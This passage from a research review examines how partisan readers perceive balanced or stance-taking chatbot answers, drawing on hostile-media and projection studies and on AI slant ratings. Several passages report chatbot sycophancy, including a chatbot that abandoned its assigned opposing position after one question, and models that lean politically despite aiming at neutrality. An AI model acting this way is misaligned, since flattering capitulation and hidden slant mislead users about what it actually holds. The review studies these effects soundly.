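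But apart from its larger audience, a newspaper differs from a student in having professional authors, an editorial line and perhaps a reputation for bias. Some of the evidence in the *Handbook* avoids this problem. One experiment found that a national newspaper drew less favourable readings than a regional one. A study of an election campaign found that hostile perceptions weakened as the race became less competitive, when voters presumably had less reason to worry about how the news was influencing others.

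There are few direct replications. Krismer found an average gap of 0.71 for texts with a large supposed audience and 0.20 for texts with a small one. But the second figure comes from five results in three studies, and the difference was not statistically significant after he corrected for testing several factors. Two of the three studies were Gunther's own. In his 2006 follow-up with Janice Liebhart, the gaps were about 0.5 for large audiences and about zero for small ones. In the third study, by another researcher, the gap was about 0.5 for both audience sizes. Reach explains Gunther's results well, but the explanation still needs support from other teams.

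### Whose side the source is on

Scott Reid proposed a different account in *A Self-Categorization Explanation for the Hostile Media Effect* (2012). He argued that when a dispute makes people think of themselves as members of a group, they compare their group with its rivals and exaggerate the distance between the two. A balanced text can then seem to side with the rivals, particularly if its author is one of them.

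In several experiments in the *Handbook* that fit this account, researchers kept the text the same and changed only its supposed publisher. Indonesian students thought an article was biased against Christians when they believed it came from a Muslim newspaper, and against Muslims when they believed it came from a Christian one. American liberals found an election story more hostile than conservatives did when it was labeled Fox News, and the pattern reversed when it was labeled CNN. Sports fans were less inclined to see bias in a balanced story about their team if it came from their hometown paper.

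In a 2009 study, Gunther, Miller and Liebhart distinguished between identifying with a group and holding extreme attitudes, both of which are usually called "partisan". People who identified with a group took a less favourable view of media coverage, while people with extreme attitudes took a more favourable one. If this holds generally, a member of a campaign group and a strong supporter of police reform who belongs to no group might read the same balanced answer in opposite ways, even if they had identical opinions about police budgets.

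Reach and group identity can operate at the same time. A party member, for example, has more reason than most people to worry about what a national newspaper tells undecided voters.

### A private answer from a source with millions of users

A chatbot's answer is like the student's essay in that one person reads it, often alone, and it may exist nowhere else. But it also resembles the newspaper, because the same system answers millions of people and its users know that.

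If the reach account is right, how readers see the answer should depend on which of these facts they have in mind. Someone who asks for help with her own ballot is probably thinking about her own decision, which makes her more likely to see the answer as friendly. Someone who has just read that chatbots may sway an election could see the same answer and wonder how it affects everybody else. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same answer, then telling half of them that the chatbot wrote it only for them and the other half that it gives this answer to all its users.

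Chatbot users also choose to ask, and choice seems to reduce hostile readings. In a 2008 experiment described in the *Handbook*, opposing camps each saw bias against themselves in a balanced article they had to read. When they picked the article themselves, their ratings did not differ significantly. Choice may work partly by letting people with no interest in politics avoid the subject, in which case it would not help with committed partisans. Nor would it help with AI summaries in search results, which appear whether or not anyone asked for them. These summaries are also more like a newspaper than a private conversation is, so the reach account predicts more hostile readings of them.

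### News that readers believe an AI wrote

Unlike the student and the newspaper, a chatbot is a machine. Some researchers expect this to make balanced answers seem less hostile, because people may assume that machines are more objective than humans, a mental shortcut known as the machine heuristic.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), the closest test with a full balanced text, reports two preregistered experiments with 1,197 Americans. All of them read the same article about gun regulation, supposedly from *USA Today*, which contained no judgments and a matched number of arguments for and against. The researchers told some readers that a journalist had written it, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together.

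In both experiments, readers who believed an AI was the author saw less hostile bias. The joint byline had no overall effect. The researchers had predicted that people who already liked AI would respond best to it, but the benefit appeared only among those with negative or moderate views of AI. The researchers collected their data in September and November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. If familiarity or enthusiasm removes the benefit, it may be smaller now.

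*Ai journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) reports two more experiments, with 235 and 279 American adults, which again supported the idea that an AI byline makes news seem less hostile through the machine heuristic. The experiment they replicated is weaker evidence about balanced answers, because its participants saw only a neutral headline about a report on abortion, with no arguments for either side to object to.

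An AI byline may still reduce trust. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people trusted human journalists more than AI ones but thought the AI ones less biased. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (2025), 2,011 Americans evaluated news items whose sources the researchers varied, and they judged items attributed to AI as harshly as items from the other party's outlets. These judgments concerned trustworthiness and people's behaviour towards the news, so they measure approval and do not contradict the finding about bias.

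Readers can also assign a side to an AI. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) reports an experiment in China that compares foreign and domestic chatbots correcting false climate change claims that involve rivalry between countries. The design is the same as the Indonesian one, with chatbots in place of newspapers. But a correction takes a position, so even this experiment does not test a balanced answer.

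Rewriting a text can make readers on the other side trust it more, but softening its wording may not be enough. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had language models rewrite opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC. Replacing emotive words with milder ones made no difference to conservative readers. Reframing the issue made them rate the headlines as more trustworthy and more complete, and liberals did not turn against the reframed versions. These ratings measure approval, and the original headlines were slanted, but the results suggest that a neutral tone won't placate a reader who objects to how an answer frames the question.

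### What tips a balanced text one way or the other

| | Towards projection | Towards a hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A vague or hedged position that leaves room for optimism | Specific arguments for the other side, or bad news for one's own |
| Source | One the reader likes or counts as an ally, with a small audience | One the reader associates with the rival side, with a large audience |
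| Reader | Thinks about her own decision and chose to read the text | Identifies with a group, knows the subject well and worries about other people |

The evidence about sources is the strongest, because researchers could change the supposed source without changing the text. For messages, the two columns mostly come from different experiments, and some of the contrast may come from the questions they asked. Research on vague candidates asked where a politician stood, while research on news asked which side a report favoured. *Is Bad News Biased?* (Perryman, Foley and Wagner, 2020), an experiment with 863 people, is one exception. Partisans tended to see news stories about election polls as biased against their candidate, and more so when the poll showed him behind. A balanced answer can have the same problem if it reports a fact that hurts one side, even if it treats the arguments evenly.

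An AI byline seems to make some readers less suspicious of slant, but none of these experiments showed that it makes them think the text agrees with them.

Users who trust a chatbot are already likely to read their own view into a hedged verdict, and the privacy of the conversation should add to this tendency. A hostile reading is more likely from a party activist who comes across an AI summary she didn't ask for, made by a company she thinks is against her party, that sets out her opponents' best arguments in full.

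## Experiments that ask people which side the chatbot took

Research on candidates, comedians and newspapers can only suggest how people will read a chatbot. Two recent experiments give more direct evidence, because the researchers showed people text from an AI and asked what position it took. But the AI took a side in both experiments, so the results show how often people misread a position that is in the text. There is much less evidence about how people read an answer that takes no position.

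### A chatbot that began with "I disagree with you"

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether political conversations that surprise people reduce hostility between the parties. In September 2025 they recruited 1,983 American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each person chose from a list the issue that mattered most to them, wrote a few sentences about their position, and discussed it for up to four exchanges with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

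The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot spoke as a member of the person's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with what the person had written. They instructed it to open its first reply with a sentence such as "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I disagree with you."

Immediately afterwards, people said whether the chatbot had "mostly" agreed or disagreed with their views. About 27% gave the wrong answer, but the errors were very unevenly spread.

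| Chatbot's role | People | Said it mostly agreed | Said it mostly disagreed | Misread the stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing member of own party | 488 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Agreeing member of other party | 496 | 81.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Disagreeing member of other party | 497 | 37.2% | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| Disagreeing member of own party | 502 | 46.4% | 53.6% | 46.4% |

Most people who misjudged the chatbot's side thought it agreed with them. Across both parties, 42% of the people whose chatbot disagreed with them said it had mostly agreed, while only 11% of those whose chatbot agreed made the opposite mistake.

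The party label also mattered, but less. People were more likely to say the chatbot agreed with them when it was labeled as a member of their own party, by 15 percentage points when it did agree and by 9 points when it disagreed. That is consistent with people assuming that their own party shares their views and the other party doesn't. But this assumption can't explain most of the errors, because people misread a disagreeing chatbot from the other party about ten times as often as an agreeing one from their own, even though both behaved as the assumption predicts.

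Carelessness is not a good explanation either. People who guessed at random would be wrong half the time in every condition, so an error rate of 3.5% with an agreeing ally means at most about 7% were guessing. The typical participant also spent around 30 seconds reading each message.

### Projection, politeness or a chatbot that gave way

Projection would explain why most errors overstated agreement, and why they were most common when an ally disagreed. The term doesn't strictly fit, because the chatbot had stated its view. But a person who hopes for agreement could still give more weight to friendly remarks after the opening sentence.

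The research on vague candidates gives only partial support, because voters in that research were not pessimistic about the other party's candidates. Here, 18.5% of people said that an opponent who agreed with them had mostly disagreed, which is closer to a hostile reading.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot's tone may have made its disagreement less obvious, since they had told it to stay respectful throughout. People who disagree politely often start by acknowledging the other person's concern and granting part of their argument. Suppose a chatbot wrote, "I disagree with you about the police budget, but you're right that slow responses cost lives, and I want safe streets as much as you do." Its position on the budget is clear, but it disagrees on one point and agrees on two, so a reader asked whether it "mostly" agreed could reasonably hesitate. The researchers had also told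 the chatbot to acknowledge the user's stance when it said goodbye, and people who used all their turns read that goodbye just before the question.

Politeness would explain why so many people misread even an opponent's stance, when they presumably expected disagreement. People's feelings about the parties, which they rated from 0 to 100, give this explanation some indirect support. Those who had talked to a disagreeing opponent felt 2.3 points warmer towards the other party than those who had talked to an agreeing ally. When Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had read the stance correctly, the difference fell to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps some people mistook courtesy for agreement and liked the other party better as a result. However, those who noticed the disagreement may have differed from the rest before the conversation. The experiment also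 had no blunt chatbot for comparison, so it did not test the effect of tone.

A third possibility is that the chatbot conceded some points, in which case many of the people who "misread" it were right. Sycophancy makes this plausible, and the researchers evidently met the problem while designing the experiment. They gave the disagreeing chatbot longer instructions to prevent "overly accommodating responses", especially when it had to disagree with a member of its own party. People made the most errors in that condition. The 9-point difference between disagreeing allies and disagreeing opponents may therefore reflect what the chatbot wrote rather than what people wanted to read.

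The additional instructions may even have made matters worse. The chatbot was told that people underestimate how much they agree with the other party and that it should correct this misperception. If it followed these instructions while posing as an opponent, it could easily have started looking for common ground.

Before the experiment, one member of the team read 100 simulated replies and judged that 97 clearly kept to the assigned party and stance. This is good evidence that the chatbot began in its assigned role, but each reply answered a single invented message, so the check could not show whether the chatbot would hold its position after a real person had argued back several times. At least one chatbot has reportedly given up its position: in Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, a participant whose chatbot should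 always have opposed her complained that "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". That chatbot ran on the older GPT-3.5.

Transcripts of the conversations could separate the three explanations. Coders who did not know a participant's answer could mark whether each reply kept to the assigned position and how much it conceded. If people reported agreement mainly where the chatbot had conceded, most of the apparent errors would not be errors. If errors were still common where it had kept to its position, the coders could check whether the errors increased with the number of courteous phrases. To test for projection, the researchers could show the same transcripts to people with no stake in the issue. If these outsiders also said that the chatbot had mostly agreed with the participant, the cause would be the wording, but if only the participants said so, it would more likely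 be projection. Kim and colleagues list variables derived from the conversation logs among their public data, but they do not mention transcripts.

For now, politeness and real concessions seem to explain most of the errors better than projection does. The instructions called for courtesy, and more than a third of people said that even a disagreeing opponent agreed with them, though they had little reason to see that opponent as an ally. Projection may well have contributed, but we can't tell how much from this experiment because every participant read a different text.

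Approval can also closely follow perceived stance. On a five-point scale, people were 0.8 points less satisfied with a disagreeing ally than with an agreeing one, and the gap was 1.1 points among those who read the stance correctly. People who missed the disagreement were apparently happier with the conversation, but people who enjoyed it may have been more inclined to say the chatbot had agreed.

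### Weak beliefs and hedged answers

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against two possible reasons why people misread AI answers, namely that the people have strong views and that the answers are full of hedges. If both reasons applied, a committed supporter of a policy would read "might" or "it is not clear" as a sign that the AI was on her side.

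They recruited 304 Americans, each of whom judged 24 claims. Half were factual claims, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and half were opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For each claim, the procedure was as follows:

1. The participant placed a slider between 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) and 100% (certainly true, or completely agree). The slider could not rest at 50%, so everyone had to lean one way.
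2. She read a short AI response. On factual claims it always gave the correct answer, and on opinions it supported her initial view half the time and opposed it half the time.
3. She said which side the AI had taken, choosing between "true" and "false" or between "agree" and "disagree", and placed the slider again.

The researchers varied how much detail each response contained and how confident it sounded. The least confident responses included hedges such as "I'm not sure", the most confident used words such as "undoubtedly", and the rest used neither.

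People misread the AI's stance in 712 trials (9.8%). Wu and colleagues found no significant effect of confidence or detail. Assuming each level of confidence made up a third of the trials, or about 2,430, people misread 10.1% of the hedged responses, 9.0% of the neutral ones and 10.2% of the very confident ones. A rough calculation, which ignores that each person contributed many trials, puts the error rate for hedged responses between 0.5 percentage points below and 2.8 points above the rate for neutral ones, so hedging could have caused a few extra errors, but not many.

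People who started out less certain of their beliefs were modestly more likely to misread the AI (p = 0.007). If people misread mainly to protect opinions they cherish, those with weak beliefs should have misread less, because they have less to protect. A more ordinary explanation is that people with firm views quickly notice whether a text supports them, while people who have barely thought about the subject have nothing to compare the text with. They may also be less interested and read less carefully.

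Wu and colleagues measured how certain people were about single claims, not how attached they were to a party or cause, so the finding doesn't mean that partisans are good readers. A person can be very sure where the Olympics took place without caring about it. Wu and colleagues also don't report how many of the errors leaned towards the reader's own view, which we would need to know before calling them projection.

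The hedges also expressed doubt without offering an alternative. For example, "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" names only one city. Hedging in a chatbot's answer about abortion or policing often includes arguments for the other side, which give readers on that side much more to read as agreement. The result is good evidence that a few uncertain words do not hide a position, but weaker evidence of how people read a hedged verdict that follows two paragraphs of opposing arguments.

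Some errors may have had nothing to do with stance. In the factual task, the AI answered a related question, and participants had to work out what the answer implied about the claim. In the opinion task, some people may have taken "agree" to mean that the AI agreed with them, when the researchers meant that it agreed with the statement. These errors would occur at about the same rate whatever the tone, which would make a real effect of hedging harder to detect.

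The error rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment was almost three times as high as in Wu and colleagues', although Kim's participants had chosen issues they cared about and the chatbot had announced its position. The obvious difference is that Wu and colleagues showed people one short text at a time, with no conversation in which the AI could be polite to them or change course. The gap fits the view that the style of the conversation caused many of the errors, but the experiments also differed in topics, participants and question wording.

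### When a misread answer moves people the wrong way

Wu and colleagues also compared people's beliefs before and after they read the response. In 19.3% of all trials, belief moved against the side the AI had actually taken. This happened in about 75% of the trials in which people misread the stance, compared with 13% of those in which they read it correctly. Misreadings made up less than a tenth of all trials but nearly two fifths of those in which belief moved against the AI's side.

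Many of these people were probably moving toward the position they thought the AI held. Someone who trusts the AI but misreads a response supporting a claim as opposing it will become more doubtful about the claim. When the researchers reclassified the trials by the stance people perceived, the share that moved against the AI fell from 19.3% to 12.2%.

The link does not prove that misreading caused the change in belief. The question about the AI's stance appeared on the same page as the second slider, so a person who had already changed her mind could have described the AI's position to match her new view. Misunderstanding the claim could also have affected both answers.

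People's beliefs moved against the AI's stance in about 23% of the trials with hedged responses and just under 18% of the others. Hedges did not noticeably change which side people thought the AI had taken, but they seem to have made the AI less persuasive. A researcher who measured only attitude change might have concluded that people were misreading the hedged responses, when they mostly understood them and were unconvinced.

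The text in this experiment always favoured one side, and people who misread it usually moved towards the side they thought it had taken, which was not necessarily their own. If the same link holds for balanced answers, projection could make both sides more certain, but that is still a guess.

### A chatbot that argued both sides

Song and colleagues did include a balanced chatbot. They had 83 students each talk to one of three versions of GPT-3.5 about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One version always opposed the student's arguments, another always supported them, and the third gave one argument for the student's view and one against it. Each student then discussed the topic with a person who worked for the researchers and followed a script.

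| | Balanced (29) | Opposing (27) | Reinforcing (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their opinion after the chatbot | 31% | 59% | 33% |
| Average trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more opinions than the balanced one, and students trusted it significantly less than either of the others. The change of opinion is attitude change, and it includes students who went from a clear view to being unsure. Trust is mostly a form of approval, although one item asked whether the advice seemed objective, which is closer to perceived slant. The researchers did not ask which side the chatbot had taken, so there is no measure of perceived stance in the only one of the three experiments where a chatbot was meant to be balanced.

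The students' comments offer a hint that some users of the balanced chatbot may have thought it was on their side. Song and colleagues write that many users of the balanced and reinforcing chatbots described friendly, informative answers that "reinforced their existing viewpoints". But that phrase is the researchers' summary of both groups together, and the comment they quote to illustrate it came from a student who had used the opposing chatbot.

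The balanced chatbot's wording may also have encouraged such a feeling. The example in the paper begins "I understand what you mean", then gives an argument for the user's view, and only then gives the opposing argument. A student would have had some reason to think this chatbot was mildly sympathetic, because it expressed understanding for her view but not for the other one. Two users on opposing sides would each have read their own side's argument first.

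The experiment is small, with nine opinion changes in each of the balanced and reinforcing groups. The researchers also acknowledge that few people have a strong identity tied to the topic. The experiment therefore offers little guidance about how a committed supporter or opponent of abortion rights would read a balanced answer.

### No direct test of an answer without a side

Neither experiment that asked about stance applies directly to balanced answers, because the chatbots took sides and participants had to choose between two options. Someone who reads a balanced answer correctly would say that it took no position, but neither survey offered that option.

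The forced choice also makes the existing figures harder to interpret. Some of the people who met Kim and colleagues' disagreeing chatbot may have thought that it partly agreed and partly disagreed with them. If all the wrong answers came from such people picking at random, about 84% of the participants in those conditions would have had to see the conversation as mixed, which seems too many. Either unsure participants tended to answer "agreed", or a good number truly believed that the chatbot had agreed with them. Offering "took no side" and "some of each" as options would help to distinguish these explanations.

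People might misread balanced answers more often, since 42% found agreement even in a conversation that opened with "I disagree with you", and a balanced answer never contradicts them. But if politeness caused most of the errors, a balanced answer that summarises two positions without addressing the reader's own view might cause fewer. Wu and colleagues' lower error rate for single texts gives some support to this second possibility, but it doesn't show what would happen if the text took no position.

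No published experiment appears to have given people on both sides of a contested question the same balanced chatbot answer and asked which position it took, though some have come close. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the items in a standard political questionnaire. The researchers found that people who detected bias were not less influenced by it. This finding involves perceived slant, but the study's main results concern attitude change. On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so a chatbot that declines to take sides on a questionnaire can still influence people in conversation.

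Both rival readings appear in research on a chatbot that helps people compare political parties before an election. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports that the odds that a user perceived bias rose by about a third with each step to the right on a scale of political views. Some participants worried that the chatbot was echoing their exact opinions, while others praised its counterarguments for making them more open-minded. The first result measures perceived slant. The comments are closer to perceived stance, but they can't show whether the users who worried about an echo were projecting their own views onto the chatbot or had noticed it adapting to them.

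The closest test of neutral texts used AI models as readers. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) had a model write a short argument from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" through "neutral" to "disagree strongly". A fresh copy of the same model then read the text and chose the position it expressed. This was done 100 times for each position on 112 debate topics. When the assigned position was neutral, the copy chose "neutral" 80% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 70% for the newer GPT-5.4. Across the nine models, the figure ranged from 31% to 92%.

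The models that read these texts had no party or opinion to defend, at least in the sense that a voter does, so projection is an unlikely cause of their mistakes. Either the supposedly neutral texts leaned to one side or the models misjudged them. Liu and colleagues' small comparison with human readers, on a single topic, suggested that both happen. A person who says that a "neutral" AI answer took a side may therefore be projecting, but may also have noticed an unintended lean.

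## Studies in which both sides rate the same chatbot answers

When a reader says a supposedly neutral answer took a side, the answer may be slanted or the reader may have misjudged it. Asking people on both sides to rate the same text helps to tell these apart, because both should be able to see a real slant. Two large American studies collected such ratings. One measured perceived slant by asking which party the answers favoured, and the other mostly measured approval. Neither asked what position an answer took, so we can only infer from the results how readers perceived its stance.

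### Comparing two answers at a time

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. The questions covered subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and tariffs, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what matters most. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 evaluations of the answers, or 18 each. Grimmer described the questions they answered in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The procedure was roughly this:

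1. A rater read two answers, with the names of the models removed.
2. She said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were.
3. She said which direction the bias ran.
4. The researchers averaged these judgments into a slant score for each model, with negative numbers for a slant towards Democrats.

OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. The names were hidden, so raters could not call an answer left-wing just because it came from OpenAI, or expect Grok to sound conservative because Elon Musk's company makes it. The experiments with newspapers and student essays showed how much knowing the source can matter.

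Comparing answers in pairs makes small differences easier to notice, but it is unlike ordinary use. A mildly slanted answer may look neutral beside a very slanted one, and asking people about bias encourages them to look for it. Someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty at home sees one answer and may never think about its slant.

An average slant score can also hide a lot of disagreement. If "favours Democrats" counts as −1, "favours Republicans" as +1 and "no slant" as 0, a score of −0.17 could mean that 17% of raters saw a Democratic slant and the rest saw none. It could also mean that 50% saw a Democratic slant and 33% a Republican one, in which case many raters would have misjudged the text.

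### Both parties saw a slant towards Democrats

In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that raters perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw it in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Raters perceived the largest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's.

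Hall describes a later round, from the late summer of 2025, in his essay *AI's Political Architecture*. Every major model in that round except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok scored as the most left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models.

| | Democrats would say the answers favour | Republicans would say the answers favour |
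|---|---|---|
| If everyone projected | Democrats | Republicans |
| If everyone read them as hostile | Republicans | Democrats |
| What the raters said about most models | Democrats | Democrats, more strongly |

Projection alone would explain only the Democrats' ratings in the last row, and hostile reading alone would explain only the Republicans'. A simpler explanation is that many of the chatbot answers did lean left. For example, one of Alibaba's models argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

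A later test of newer models supports this explanation. The Washington Post put questions from the study to six models and had a reporter check whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, while 93% of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides. Raters had also placed OpenAI and Google at opposite ends a year earlier. However, the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

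Republicans saw a stronger Democratic slant in the answers than Democrats did, and a real slant would not explain that gap. The gap fits the relative version of the hostile media effect. It doesn't fit projection, because Democrats would then have added their own view to the text and seen the stronger slant. Different standards of fairness could also produce the gap, even if both sides understood every sentence.

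Most of these answers weren't balanced, so the result provides little evidence on whether people project their own views onto text that takes no side. It does show that partisans can recognise a slant in their own favour, so a Democrat doesn't automatically take a left-leaning answer for the plain truth.

### Asking the models to be neutral

Westwood and his co-authors also told models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers, which come much closer to being balanced. Harrison describes one from a Google model, which acknowledged uncertainty about the death penalty, gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no broad consensus. The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often.

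People perceived less slant in the even-handed answers and thought they were higher quality. The change was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models again. This is evidence against a strong form of hostile reading, in which Republicans would treat every even-handed answer as an attack and so would not notice an improvement.

It is harder to tell whether the neutral answers led to more projection. Suppose that, of 100 Republican raters, 40 think an answer favours Democrats, 20 think it favours Republicans and 40 see no slant. On the simple scale above, the average is −0.20. The researchers then show them a neutral version, and the average moves to −0.10. Ten people changing their minds could explain this. They may have seen a Democratic slant before and now correctly see none, or they may have seen no slant before and now think the answer favours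 Republicans, which would be projection. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the average, but they can from the individual judgments, which also show how many people saw any slant at all.

The raters may also have responded to the wording. A reader who sees "careful consideration" and "both sides" may conclude that an answer is neutral without checking whether its arguments are equally strong. That reader would usually be right that the answer doesn't take a position, but could miss a slant in its arguments.

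### Rating answers by approval

Stray and colleagues, whose police budget example appears in the first section, relied much more on balanced answers. They collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 Americans and released them as a public dataset called PARETO.

For each of 20 issues, the researchers took ten questions, almost all from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral ("Should Abortion be legal?") to charged ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Each question received eight answers, 1,600 in total. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and one balanced answer.

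GPT-5.4 wrote each balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of the same length. It added a short opening that addressed the question and a closing about the trade-offs, with an instruction not to take a side. The "for" paragraph came first in half of the answers, so any advantage from coming second should cancel out on average.

Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. The analysis therefore groups people by their position on each issue rather than by party. This grouping suits a test of projection because a Democrat who supports the death penalty would project support for it. It also matters in practice because most participants did not consistently take the liberal or the conservative side across their four issues.

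Participants did not write the questions, though. They were asked to imagine that an AI had given the answer shown, and the question often came from someone who disagreed with them. People may be less inclined to see an answer as agreeing with them when it is addressed to someone else.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues propose that a politically neutral answer is one that earns as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal, which they call maximum equal approval. They scored responses to "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree") and averaged the scores within each side.

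The definition has two parts. First, discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other answer scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. Then choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

y* = argmin over y in P of |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval scores for answer y, and y* is the chosen answer. The following scores for five answers about the police budget are invented.

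| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the proposal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Argues against it | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Favours it, with some reservations | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Sets out both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer the answer that sets out both cases, which rules the refusal out. That answer has the smallest gap of the remaining four, so it is selected. The first part of the definition prevents a model from achieving equality by giving answers that both sides dislike.

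Researchers can apply the formula only to answers they have tested, so the winner may not be the best possible answer. Stray and colleagues also tried other measures of equality, such as the ratio of the two scores, and found that the choice of measure made little difference to which answers won.

### How the balanced answers scored

| Average approval over 20 issues (0 to 1) | Conservative side | Liberal side |
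|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Answer arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Answer arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The balanced answer had the maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer had it on more than three. Giving the two sides equal paragraphs did not guarantee such a small gap between them, since one side might have trusted AI less or thought GPT-5.4 had chosen weak arguments for its position.

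Each side's approval was about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued its own case, a drop of less than 10%. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% for the conservative side on abortion and 14% for the liberal side on police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. That is plausible, but some people may have disliked how the answer put their own case, since equal length doesn't ensure equal quality.

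Answers to charged questions received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially among the models' default answers. A charged question usually assumes something that one side disputes. Challenging the assumption can annoy people who share it, while accepting it can annoy everyone else. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided leading questions, so their raters probably saw answers to easier questions than many users ask.

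### Do people prefer neutral answers to ones that agree with them?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether people prefer neutral answers to ones that favor their own side. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their party preference. In Hall's essay, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers judged to have no slant. But in Stray and colleagues' study, people gave the highest approval to answers that argued their own side.

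The likely reason is that the studies sorted the answers differently. Hall grouped them by how slanted people judged them to be, and Stray and colleagues grouped them by how GPT-5.4 had written them. A rater who likes an answer that supports her view may also call it unslanted, and her rating then counts in favour of neutral answers in Hall's comparison.

The fairness ratings suggest that this does happen. On average, agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for the balanced answers than for answers that argued only the rater's own side. People apparently thought an answer that left out the opposing side was about as fair as one that included it, so a high fairness rating can't show that a reader recognised an answer as balanced.

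### What high approval on both sides could mean

Both sides could give a balanced answer high scores because they understood it and felt fairly represented, or because each side thought the answer supported its view. They may also have paid little attention to the answer's position and liked its calm, courteous style.

The average scores are compatible with very different mixtures of these readings. In one hypothetical case, 78% of people on each side think the balanced answer backs them and approve of it as much as an answer arguing their own case. The other 22% think it backs their opponents and approve of it as little as an answer arguing the opposing case. The conservative side then averages 0.78 × 0.74 + 0.22 × 0.47 = 0.68, and the liberal side 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.48 = 0.69. Stray and colleagues observed these same scores, although everyone in this example has misread the answer.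 The scores would also be the same if everyone had understood it and mildly approved.

Ratings of the individual statements also don't show whether people felt the answer endorsed their view or only represented it fairly. In either case, they would agree that it "includes my view" and deny that it was "biased against my view". The statement about bias could at least identify people who read the answer as hostile, and its ratings had the weakest correlation with the others. But it was the only negatively worded statement, and people often respond less consistently to those.

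The participants' comments are more useful evidence. After rating each answer, participants wrote what they had liked or disliked about it. The researchers had a language model label the reasons people gave in comments on answers with high ratings (an average of at least 0.75 over all seven statements).

| Reason for liking the answer | Balanced | One-sided | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, respectful tone | 88% | 78% | 75% |
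| Even-handed presentation of both sides | 66% | 14% | 29% |
| Impartial even where it may conflict with the user's view | 40% | 16% | 19% |
| Agrees with the user | 10% | 36% | 24% |
| Takes a clear, reasoned position | 9% | 26% | 20% |

These figures favour the explanation that people felt fairly represented. Two thirds of those who liked a balanced answer praised its balance, and 40% praised it for being impartial even if that might go against them, which they would be unlikely to do if they believed the answer endorsed their view. One participant wrote that an answer about taxing the wealthy "did not favor either viewpoint".

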